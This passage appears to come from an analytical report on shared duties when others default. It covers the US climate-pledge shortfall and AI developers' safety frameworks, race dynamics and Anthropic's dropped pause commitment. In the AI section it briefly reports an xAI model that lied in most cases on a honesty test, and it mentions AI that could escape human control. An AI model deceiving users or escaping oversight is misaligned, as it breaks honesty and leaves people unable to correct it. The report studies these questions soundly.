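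This is mostly convincing, but deciding what is still possible takes some judgement. Rogelj explains that the modellers tied the near-term growth of wind, solar, nuclear power and carbon storage to current trends and planned projects. Some of those plans are limited because governments chose not to support them, so their unwillingness restricts growth in the model just as a physical limit would. The modellers also restricted bioenergy to protect food supplies and wildlife. Without that restriction the peak might be lower, but poor people might pay more for food, which is the kind of burden on third parties that Caney describes. UNEP was probably right to accept a higher peak instead, but that was a decision about who should bear the shortfall, which forecasting could not settle.

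The new path also leaves more work for later generations. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or eight years of emissions at the current rate. UNEP is unsure whether this can be done, and even on its own path the chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 is only about 50%. Climate Action Tracker also accepts that warming will pass 1.5°C, but it sets a lower target for 2100, 1.2–1.3°C.

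The benchmark does become a lower target if a government uses it to work out what it owes. Suppose a state was responsible for a tenth of the old gap, or 2.5 billion tonnes. It cannot say that it now owes only 1.6 billion because its own delay made it impossible to cut the other 0.9 billion. It still owes something for those 0.9 billion tonnes, such as help with adaptation or later carbon removal. People on low-lying islands have the clearest claim to such help. Health Policy Watch reports a projection that a further 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific.

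### How many tonnes are missing

In December 2024, a month before leaving office, the Biden administration pledged to cut net American emissions 61–66% below their 2005 level by 2035. The earlier pledge for 2030 was 50–52%. Net emissions are what remains after subtracting the carbon that forests and soils absorb. They were about 6.6 billion tonnes in 2005, so the pledge would have reduced them to 2.2 to 2.6 billion.

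After the rollback, the research firm Rhodium Group projected that emissions would be 26–35% below the 2005 level in 2035. The midpoint of that range, 30.5%, is 33 percentage points short of the pledge's midpoint of 63.5%, a gap of about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The shortfall could be as small as 1.7 billion tonnes or as large as 2.6 billion, depending on which ends of the two ranges are compared.

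Trump's policies caused part of the shortfall. The Princeton estimate of 470 million tonnes is about a fifth of it, while Rhodium's projections from before and after the rollback suggest about half. The rest already existed because Biden had promised larger cuts than American laws would deliver. The willing states face the same total shortfall whatever its cause.

Covering the American shortfall would also leave most of the world's emissions gap open. The shortfall of 2.2 billion tonnes is about a seventh of UNEP's 16-billion-tonne gap, if UNEP no longer counts the American pledge in that figure, as its explanation of the worse outlook suggests.

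### Dividing 2.2 billion tonnes

Suppose the European Union, China, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed to make these cuts. All four have set targets for 2035, but they are willing states only in a loose sense, as explained below. The table gives rounded figures for their yearly income (GDP at market exchange rates), their populations, and the carbon dioxide they have emitted from fossil fuels since the industrial revolution.

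| | Income, $ trillion | Population, millions | Past emissions, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 19.4 | 450 | 305 |
| China | 18.7 | 1,410 | 285 |
| Japan | 4.0 | 124 | 70 |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 69 | 80 |
| Total | 45.7 | 2,053 | 740 |

Each party's part is its own figure divided by the total, times 2.2 billion tonnes. If the cuts were shared out by income, for example, the European Union would take 19.4 ÷ 45.7 × 2.2, or 0.93 billion tonnes. The next table gives each part in billions of tonnes, followed by the party's 2035 target if it added those cuts to its pledge.

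| | Pledge for 2035 | By income | By population | By past emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (below 1990) | 66–72.5% | 0.93 (86–92%) | 0.48 (77–83%) | 0.91 (86–92%) |
| China (below its peak) | 7–10% | 0.90 (13–16%) | 1.51 (18–21%) | 0.85 (13–16%) |
| Japan (below 2013) | 60% | 0.19 (74%) | 0.13 (69%) | 0.21 (75%) |
| United Kingdom (below 1990) | 81% | 0.17 (102%) | 0.07 (90%) | 0.24 (110%) |

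The percentages are based on assumed starting emissions of about 4.7 billion tonnes for the European Union, 14 billion for China at its peak, 1.4 billion for Japan and 0.81 billion for the United Kingdom.

Dividing the missing cuts by income or by past emissions gives similar results, except that Britain's share is larger by past emissions because it industrialised first. Under either rule, the European Union and Japan would have to reach roughly their 2040 targets (cuts of 90% and 73%) five years early. Britain would have to cut more than all its planned remaining emissions, which it could do only by removing carbon from the air or paying for cuts abroad.

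Dividing the missing cuts by population is the worst of the three rules. It would require China to make extra cuts larger than its entire pledge, and it would assign China and Britain the same extra cuts per person, although Britain's income per person is about four times China's. If India joined the group, it would have to make 41% of the extra cuts. Population makes more sense as a rule for dividing permitted emissions, because a country with more people would then receive a larger share.

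Dividing the missing cuts by total income also puts a rather heavy burden on China. Counting only income above $8,500 per person, the threshold in the index described earlier, would raise the European Union's share to 1.2 billion tonnes and lower China's to 0.5 billion. This calculation uses average incomes, so it is cruder than the index, which accounts for how income is spread within each country.

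None of these divisions seems impossibly expensive. At an assumed $100 a tonne, the extra cuts would cost $220 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the four parties' combined income. If carbon leakage were 27%, the average Chen and colleagues found in modelling studies, the four would have to cut 3 billion tonnes to lower world emissions by 2.2 billion, and the cost would rise to about 0.7% of income. The deadline is a harder problem, since a government can't rebuild its power grid and heating systems by 2035 just by spending more.

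Some of the missing cuts could still happen in the United States. Pring cites a 2025 study estimating that states could reduce nationwide emissions by 46% without the federal government, at almost the same cost as federal action. Twenty-four states and territories belong to an alliance that still pursues ambitious targets. Pring also reports an estimate that a group of G20 countries, by coordinating their carbon charges on heavy industry, could cut emissions by 570 million tonnes a year without the United States, about a quarter of the American shortfall.

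### What other governments did

On 24 July 2025 China and the European Union issued a joint statement on climate change, in which both promised to strengthen their targets and meet them. Gibson treats the statement as a sign that new leaders are filling the gap left by the United States (*As U.S. steps back from climate leadership, China and other nations step*). That September China's president, Xi Jinping, announced the cut of 7–10%, which was China's first promise to reduce its total emissions. The European Union settled on its range in November.

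The European Union's 2035 target includes nothing to cover the United States' missing cuts. The union had already promised a cut of 55% by 2030 and net zero by 2050. A straight line between those two points passes through 66.25% in 2035, the lower end of the target range. The upper end, 72.5%, lies on a straight line from 55% in 2030 to 90% in 2040, and the European Commission had recommended the 90% target in February 2024, before Trump's re-election. The union might have responded to the United States' withdrawal by weakening these plans, so keeping them had some value, but it was not extra effort.

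China's target may not add much to what its policies would achieve anyway. In November 2025 the Mail & Guardian reported UNEP's warning that some of the new pledges were no more ambitious than existing policies. The G20's new targets for 2035 would cut emissions by 2.8 billion tonnes compared with current policies. That total still included the American pledge, which by the estimate above accounted for most of it.

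Simon Stiell, the head of UN Climate Change, was more positive in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), saying that "all other nations are stepping forward together". Ten months later, Climate Action Tracker concluded that the 2035 pledges had not meaningfully improved the outlook for 2100. It named Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as countries rolling back their policies.

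In one straightforward case, private donors took up some of the United States' slack. In January 2025 Michael Bloomberg announced that his foundation and other American funders would pay what the country owed the UN climate secretariat, which normally gets about a fifth of its core budget from the United States. Everyone knew who had defaulted and by how much, and the donors had no duty to pay the government's bill beyond the taxes they already owed. But the money came to some millions of dollars a year, and it paid for staff and meetings rather than emission cuts.

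COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya in November 2026, might have produced a joint response, but it failed to adopt its main political text. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. About 80 countries signed a separate goal of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035.

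In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union for the pact's collapse. They wrote for the advocacy organisation Third World Network and relied partly on unnamed sources. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were ready to accept the pact even though it was weak on finance. One negotiator, in their account, accused the Europeans of hypocrisy for buying African gas.

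The two accounts are compatible. The European Union wanted the others to commit to more, and many of them thought the EU should pay more first. The same conference put off guidance on what national pledges should contain, so the next pledges may be as hard to compare as the last ones.

### Extra effort and effort already owed

If the European Union raised its target to 90%, it might describe the additional 0.9 billion tonnes of cuts as covering for the United States. That would be true only of cuts beyond the union's own fair share, which may be well above its pledge.

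The index described earlier allows a rough check. UNEP's new path requires cutting world emissions by 45%, or about 26 billion tonnes, from their 2025 level by 2035. Under the index's projected shares for 2030, the European Union and Britain would together make 4.6 billion tonnes of that cut, but their pledges would cut less than 2 billion. China's share would be 5.7 billion, and its pledge would cut at most 1.4 billion. Japan's share would be 1.2 billion, and its pledge would cut about half a billion. The projections are well over a decade old, and the index was designed to measure effort against what emissions would have been without climate policy, so the exact figures mean little, but the differences between shares and pledges are large.

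Even if each party took on its part of the American shortfall, divided by income, its total cuts would still be below its fair share. The European Union and Britain would reach a little under 3 billion tonnes, China at most 2.3 billion and Japan about 0.7 billion. These parties therefore already owed all of the "extra" cuts in the table. By this measure none of them is a willing state, which supports Brandstedt's complaint that talk of taking up the slack assumes far more compliance than there is.

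The United States' slack is also larger than 2.2 billion tonnes. Its share of the cuts under the index is 5.7 billion tonnes, about as much as all its net emissions today, so even Biden's pledge fell well short of that share. To do its full share, the country would have had to pay for large cuts abroad as well.

A different division could change this result. If the European Union's fair share equalled its pledge, all 0.93 billion tonnes would be beyond that share. Murphy and Miller would then say that it may stop at its pledge, while Schwenkenbecher would ask it to cut as much more as it reasonably can. On the index's figures, all three would agree that the European Union should cut more. It could object that it was doing the United States' share only after cutting more than twice as much as it now promises.

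## What AI developers say they will do if rivals neglect safety

The companies that build the most capable AI systems face a choice similar to the European Union's. A developer that spends two extra months checking whether its model could help hackers pays for staff and computing time, and may lose customers to a company that releases sooner. Hospitals that escape an attack because of this testing benefit without paying, even if they use another company's model. Such testing is a *safety good*, something that lowers the risk from AI systems for people beyond the developer that pays for it. Safeguards and published research methods are also safety goods. If rivals skip this work, a careful developer has to decide whether to do less, the same or more.

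Several developers have put in writing part of what they will do if rivals neglect safety. The major American developers each publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities needs. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they promised governments that they would keep to their frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

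### The clauses on rivals

OpenAI has the plainest clause on how it would respond to a less careful rival. When it updated its framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

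If OpenAI's standard called for ten layers of protection and a rival released an equally capable model with three, OpenAI could drop to four, as long as this added little risk. The minimum therefore depends on how careless the rival is rather than how dangerous the model is. The condition about overall risk could keep the number higher, but OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in risk is meaningful. Once anyone can use one poorly protected model, a second may seem to add little risk. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. OpenAI later published a separate document about its legal duties and called the original framework the foundation of its approach, so the clause presumably still applies.

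Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous. Meta's framework from the same month had a similar effect, because its thresholds depended on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. A Meta model would not meet that test if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible.

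Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective that February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ greatly for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the results. The plan mostly describes efforts rather than the outcome Anthropic recommends. Australia's pledges for 2020 were similar, with one target for all circumstances and a higher one that depended on what other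 countries did.

An appendix adds three promises about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
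- If one competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises covers a close rival that neglects safety. If four competitors had excellent safeguards and a fifth had none, the second promise would not apply. Anthropic would still have its own plan and some duties to explain itself. If it judged the industry's overall risk to be high and justified going ahead partly by citing the risk from other companies' models, it would have to compare its safeguards with theirs and report what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, would both have to approve the decision.

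One passage in the policy does give developers more to do when others are careless. Anthropic recommends that developers secure their models against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside any credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats, but a powerful company that refused to join would raise the level of security the others needed. However, Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally.

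The table sorts these provisions by the three answers. Nobody has set fair shares for AI developers, so "less" means less than the company's own standard or the standard it recommends for everyone.

| Provision | If a rival neglects safety | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's requirements | OpenAI may lower them, but must stay above the rival | Less |
| Google DeepMind's recommended safeguards (2025) | Google DeepMind may decide not to adopt them | Less |
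| Meta's thresholds (2025) | A model may no longer count as uniquely dangerous | Less |
| Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic keeps to it | The same |
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | Anthropic may fall short of them | Less |
| Anthropic's reporting duties | Anthropic must account for its advocacy if it relies on comparisons with rivals | More, but not more safeguards |

A company can also do less on safety without invoking any of these clauses. Gallagher reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying models that lie more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated highly capable at cyberattacks, apparently without all the safeguards its framework required for that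 rating. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much stronger commitment in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the company's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this commitment.

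Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers, and if a careful one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. The three people who cannot lift the wardrobe merely waste their effort, but Anthropic was arguing that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, much as emission cuts would do harm if leakage exceeded 100%.

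Anthropic also admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. The seven willing states in the climate example face three states that have already defaulted, whereas Anthropic changed its promise because it expected rivals to default. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher identifies him as Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist.

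Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer account on the day of the change. He had helped METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He put more weight on flaws in the old policy than on recent changes in the competition. At its next level, the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models from hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

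He thought this distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed the line would greatly damage Anthropic and, as far as he could see, do little to benefit the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable decision. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that a model is dangerous without triggering a pause. This probably makes it easier to report honestly, but it also means that the reports have less effect.

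Karnofsky also doubted that one company's pause would alarm others into pausing too. He expected a long period in which a developer could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. He feared that people would see a pause during that period as a false alarm, and that some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity. Anthropic had already faced this uncertainty about risk. In May 2025 it strengthened its protections against the misuse of its models for weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

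### The dispute over the change

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have taken the old policy for a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But any company can do that, and critics had valued the old policy because it seemed to limit when Anthropic could choose not to pause.

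Gallagher partly agrees with Anthropic about why the old policy failed. She argues that it failed because it applied to only one company, not because its requirements were wrong. She is more critical of how Anthropic responded to California's new AI law, which covered its rivals too. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate and much less detailed framework to comply with it. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where the company could drop them without breaking the law.

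The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers cite the February decision among their reasons. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several moral philosophers, but also Guillaume Verdon, best known for wanting AI development to go faster.

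The word "quietly" is hard to defend, since Anthropic announced the February change and Karnofsky explained it at length. The accusation of racing is harder to answer, because careless rivals may explain why a company does not stop but not why it should try to be ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the company's answer. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He thinks this works best when the company is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants governments and companies to slow it down together.

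Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leader who runs both races draws its rivals into both. Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he does not know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances", which is close to what Caney calls changing the incentives. Anthropic accepts a mild version of this responsibility in its reporting duties, so the two sides disagree here mainly about how much the company has to do.

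### Developers that accepted a cost

Some developers have given something up without waiting for a rule that applied to everyone. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone could run and modify it. A filter on Moonshot's own servers would not have protected those copies, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge is copied along with the model. The gap also makes the model less useful to people who test systems for weaknesses in order to fix them, because they need much the same skills as attackers.

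However, the previous model had scored only 33%. Moonshot made its new model less dangerous than it could have been, but still far better at hacking than the previous one. Whether this counts as extra effort depends on whether one compares the new model with what Moonshot could have built or with the previous model.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks. Amodei said the company's safeguards against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic loses some weeks of sales and some of the model's help with its own work, while its rivals can carry on. But six weeks is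 much shorter than the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

There is a little evidence that rivals follow such examples. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same within hours (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). OpenAI gave up very little by promising this, and giving evaluators access does not take away a company's lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow.

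### The common minimum

Developers in the United States now share a minimum standard, which consists mostly of procedures. On 29 September 2026 leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains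 that an Illinois law taking effect at the same time is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. Gallagher points out that California and New York require companies to follow their frameworks but largely let them decide what to put in them. A developer could therefore obey both laws with a framework that allows it to do less whenever a rival does.

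## Which of the climate conclusions hold for AI developers

Leaving leakage aside, a tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany cuts makes up for a tonne that another country fails to cut. The arguments for taking up the slack rely on this, since nobody can have a duty to fill a gap that their efforts cannot fill. A careful AI developer may be unable to make up for a careless one, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can try the careless company's model, however well the careful company protects its own.

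### Sum, minimum and maximum

Whether one party can make up for what another fails to do depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three rules for how contributions combine in goods that a whole community shares. Everyone gets the total of all contributions under the *sum* rule, only as much as the smallest contribution under the *minimum* rule, and as much as the largest under the *maximum* rule.

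The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to countries in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). Emission cuts follow the sum rule. Wiping out a disease follows the minimum rule, because one country that fails to eliminate it can reinfect all the others. The polio vaccines followed the maximum rule, because researchers in the United States developed them and people worldwide now use them.

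Suppose ten AI developers each owe a safety level of 10. Seven deliver it, and the other three are at 0. The table shows what everyone gets under each rule.

| Rule | All ten at 10 | Seven at 10, three at 0 | Seven at 14.3, three at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Minimum | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 14.3 |

If the good depends on the sum of all developers' efforts, the seven compliant developers can make up the shortfall, as the willing states could. If it depends on the lowest effort, nothing the seven do to their own systems helps. If it depends on the highest effort, the good already exists, and the three defaulters have left no shortfall to make up.

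Countries have taken up slack under the minimum rule, but they had to do it abroad. By 1967 the rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home, so more vaccination there would not have helped eradicate it. Instead, they helped pay for elimination in the poor countries where the disease remained. According to Barrett, outside aid came to about $100 million, and eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The poor countries wanted to be rid of smallpox, but some of them could not afford the work. A large AI company that neglects safety can usually afford the work but doesn't want to do it, so an offer to pay may not change much.

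The rules also affect how tempting it is to shirk. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the minimum rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the maximum rule. Under the minimum rule, someone who shirks reduces the good for everyone, including herself, while under the maximum rule she can leave the work to whoever tries hardest. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) strongly confirmed this. The weaker temptation under the minimum rule helps safety only if every developer wants the good in question, because one that thinks the danger is imaginary sees no loss in contributing nothing.

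### Which rule fits which safety good

People who write about AI have known for some time that it matters how efforts combine. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper which points out that a good outcome may depend on a single actor or on some combination of actors. But Hirshleifer and Barrett were not writing about AI, so applying their rules to particular safety goods is new, and some of the cases are debatable.

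Searching public software for security holes fits the sum rule well. If ten developers each agree to use their models to check a tenth of the most important programs, and three don't check theirs, the other seven can check those programs too. A hospital that runs the software is equally safe whichever developer finds the hole.

Safeguards against misuse come closest to the minimum rule, because an attacker can try one model after another until one helps. But the rule covers only models capable enough to help with the attack. If a careful developer has the only model that can design a certain weapon, its safeguards protect everyone until a rival catches up. A six-month lead would give governments and companies six months to prepare.

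Discoveries fit the maximum rule. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect when a model is lying and publishes it, nobody has to find it again. The rule does not apply to using the discovery, since a company that never runs the test gets no protection from it.

The risk of losing control of an AI system is harder to classify. Suppose each of the seven careful developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, each of the three careless ones has a 5% chance, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 20%. If the seven halve their own risk, it falls to about 17%, so extra care does some good, as it would if the harms added up. But if the seven eliminate their risk, about 14% remains. A state can go below zero emissions by removing carbon from the air, but a developer cannot reduce the risk from its own systems below zero. To reduce the remaining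 14%, it would have to build something that protects people from other companies' systems, or get those companies to change.

### A published tool that rivals may ignore

A careful developer could publish a safety tool, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Inventing the filter follows the maximum rule, but the protection it gives may follow the minimum rule. Suppose the tool would raise a negligent developer from level 0 to level 5, and each of the three independently adopts it with probability 0.3.

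If the outcome depends on the sum, the expected gain is 4.5 units (3 × 0.3 × 5), or 15% of the missing 30. If it depends on the minimum, the level rises only if all three adopt the tool. The chance of that is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so the expected minimum is only 0.135 units (0.027 × 5).

Persuading rivals to use the tool would help much more than improving it. A filter twice as good would double the expected minimum to 0.27. Doubling each rival's probability of adopting the original filter would multiply the expected minimum by eight, to 1.08. If a law or a large customer led the three to decide together, with the probability of adoption still at 0.3, the expected minimum would be 1.5. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that the leading laboratories collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Such collaboration could produce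 better tools, but under the minimum rule it achieves little unless the negligent companies join in.

### How rivals respond

When a willing state makes extra emission cuts, emissions elsewhere can rise and partly offset them. The benefit of a developer slowing down or spending more on safety could be offset in a similar way, because its customers may move to a rival that does neither, and the rival might also speed up. Economists published several models of this in 2026, which reach different conclusions about how the rival responds.

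Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories over the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts half its computing power into making its models more capable. They get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also reports results for 25%. The laboratories go this fast because each keeps the full benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds.

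If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they devote to theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same slow pace would lower it to 6%, so the lone laboratory achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would. By Gan's figures, the chance would have been about 61% if the rivals had not reacted. Their response therefore lowers the risk slightly, which is negative leakage.

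Rivals could also respond to a slowdown by slowing down themselves. Gan finds that when one of three laboratories slows down slightly, the other two slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four laboratories, the prize has to be more than eight times that value.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. But a company that can rewrite its own safety policy may find it hard to make such a commitment convincing.

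Safety work can leak even when slowing down does not. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive at every laboratory, as it might if someone published a very good tool. If the laboratories kept to the same speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond to the lower risk by going faster, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, the laboratories give back 26–34% of the gain in this way, so most of it remains. Carbon leakage is coincidentally similar, averaging 27% in the studies that Chen and colleagues compared.

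Whether restraint can last may also depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose models become risky once they get ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can keep to a safe pace, and racing throughout is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, and one firm cannot bring about the safer one just by slowing down. In the paper's example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of about 1.5%. A purely selfish firm would refuse to slow down, but a firm with even a modest moral reason to do so could accept that loss.

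*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that the prospect of a catastrophe that would hit every player equally does not affect any player's decision whether to wait, so making the catastrophe worse would not slow anyone down. That would make sense if a player's choice had no effect on the chance of a catastrophe, but a leading developer's choice probably does affect it.

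Developers' expectations of each other may matter as much as their actions. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci 2026) models two firms that can release a product early or test it first. Suppose an early release loses $4 billion on average, which the firms would split if both released early, and a head start is worth $3 billion in later sales. A firm that expects its rival to wait should wait too, because going first would lose $4 billion to gain $3 billion. A firm that expects its rival to release early should do the same, because it would lose $2 billion but avoid giving its rival the $3 billion head start. Both firms would be better off if both waited, but each may release early out of fear that the other will. Caney's general duty to signal a willingness to cooperate therefore seems especially important for AI developers.

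None of these models measures what real companies do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a simulated race were driven to choose unsafe over safe development when they fell behind. This suggests that a developer that slows down on principle might later cut corners to catch up, and that leaders put the same pressure on everyone behind them.

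### Six conclusions, applied to developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) already compared a race to the bottom on AI safety with pollution by companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a free-riding problem much like the one between states. Caney counts firms among the agents that have failed in their climate responsibilities. But Caney, Shue, Schwenkenbecher, Murphy and Miller were writing about climate change, poverty and similar problems. The table extends their conclusions to AI developers, and they might not agree with the results.

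| Conclusion about states | For AI developers |
|---|---|
| Each owes its own share, whatever others do | Holds with changes, because nobody has agreed on the shares |
| Capable ones must do more when others default | Holds where efforts add up, but fails for safeguards that attackers can avoid by using a rival's model |
| Irreversible harm strengthens the duty | Holds |
| Unfairness to compliers does not cancel the duty | Holds with changes, because competition makes complying more expensive |
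| Defaulters owe compensation | Holds with changes, because rivals' losses are hard to measure |
| Changing the incentives may be better than doing more | Holds, usually more strongly |

### A developer's own share

Shue argues that a state must make its own share of the cuts because of the harm that the state itself does. A company that sells a model which helps someone attack a hospital has contributed to the attack, and the availability of a rival's model does not seem to excuse the company.

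The minimum rule makes this harder to defend. If three rivals have no safeguards, the minimum is already 0, and a company that removes its own safeguards doesn't change it. The company could argue that it is in the same position as the three people who cannot lift the wardrobe.

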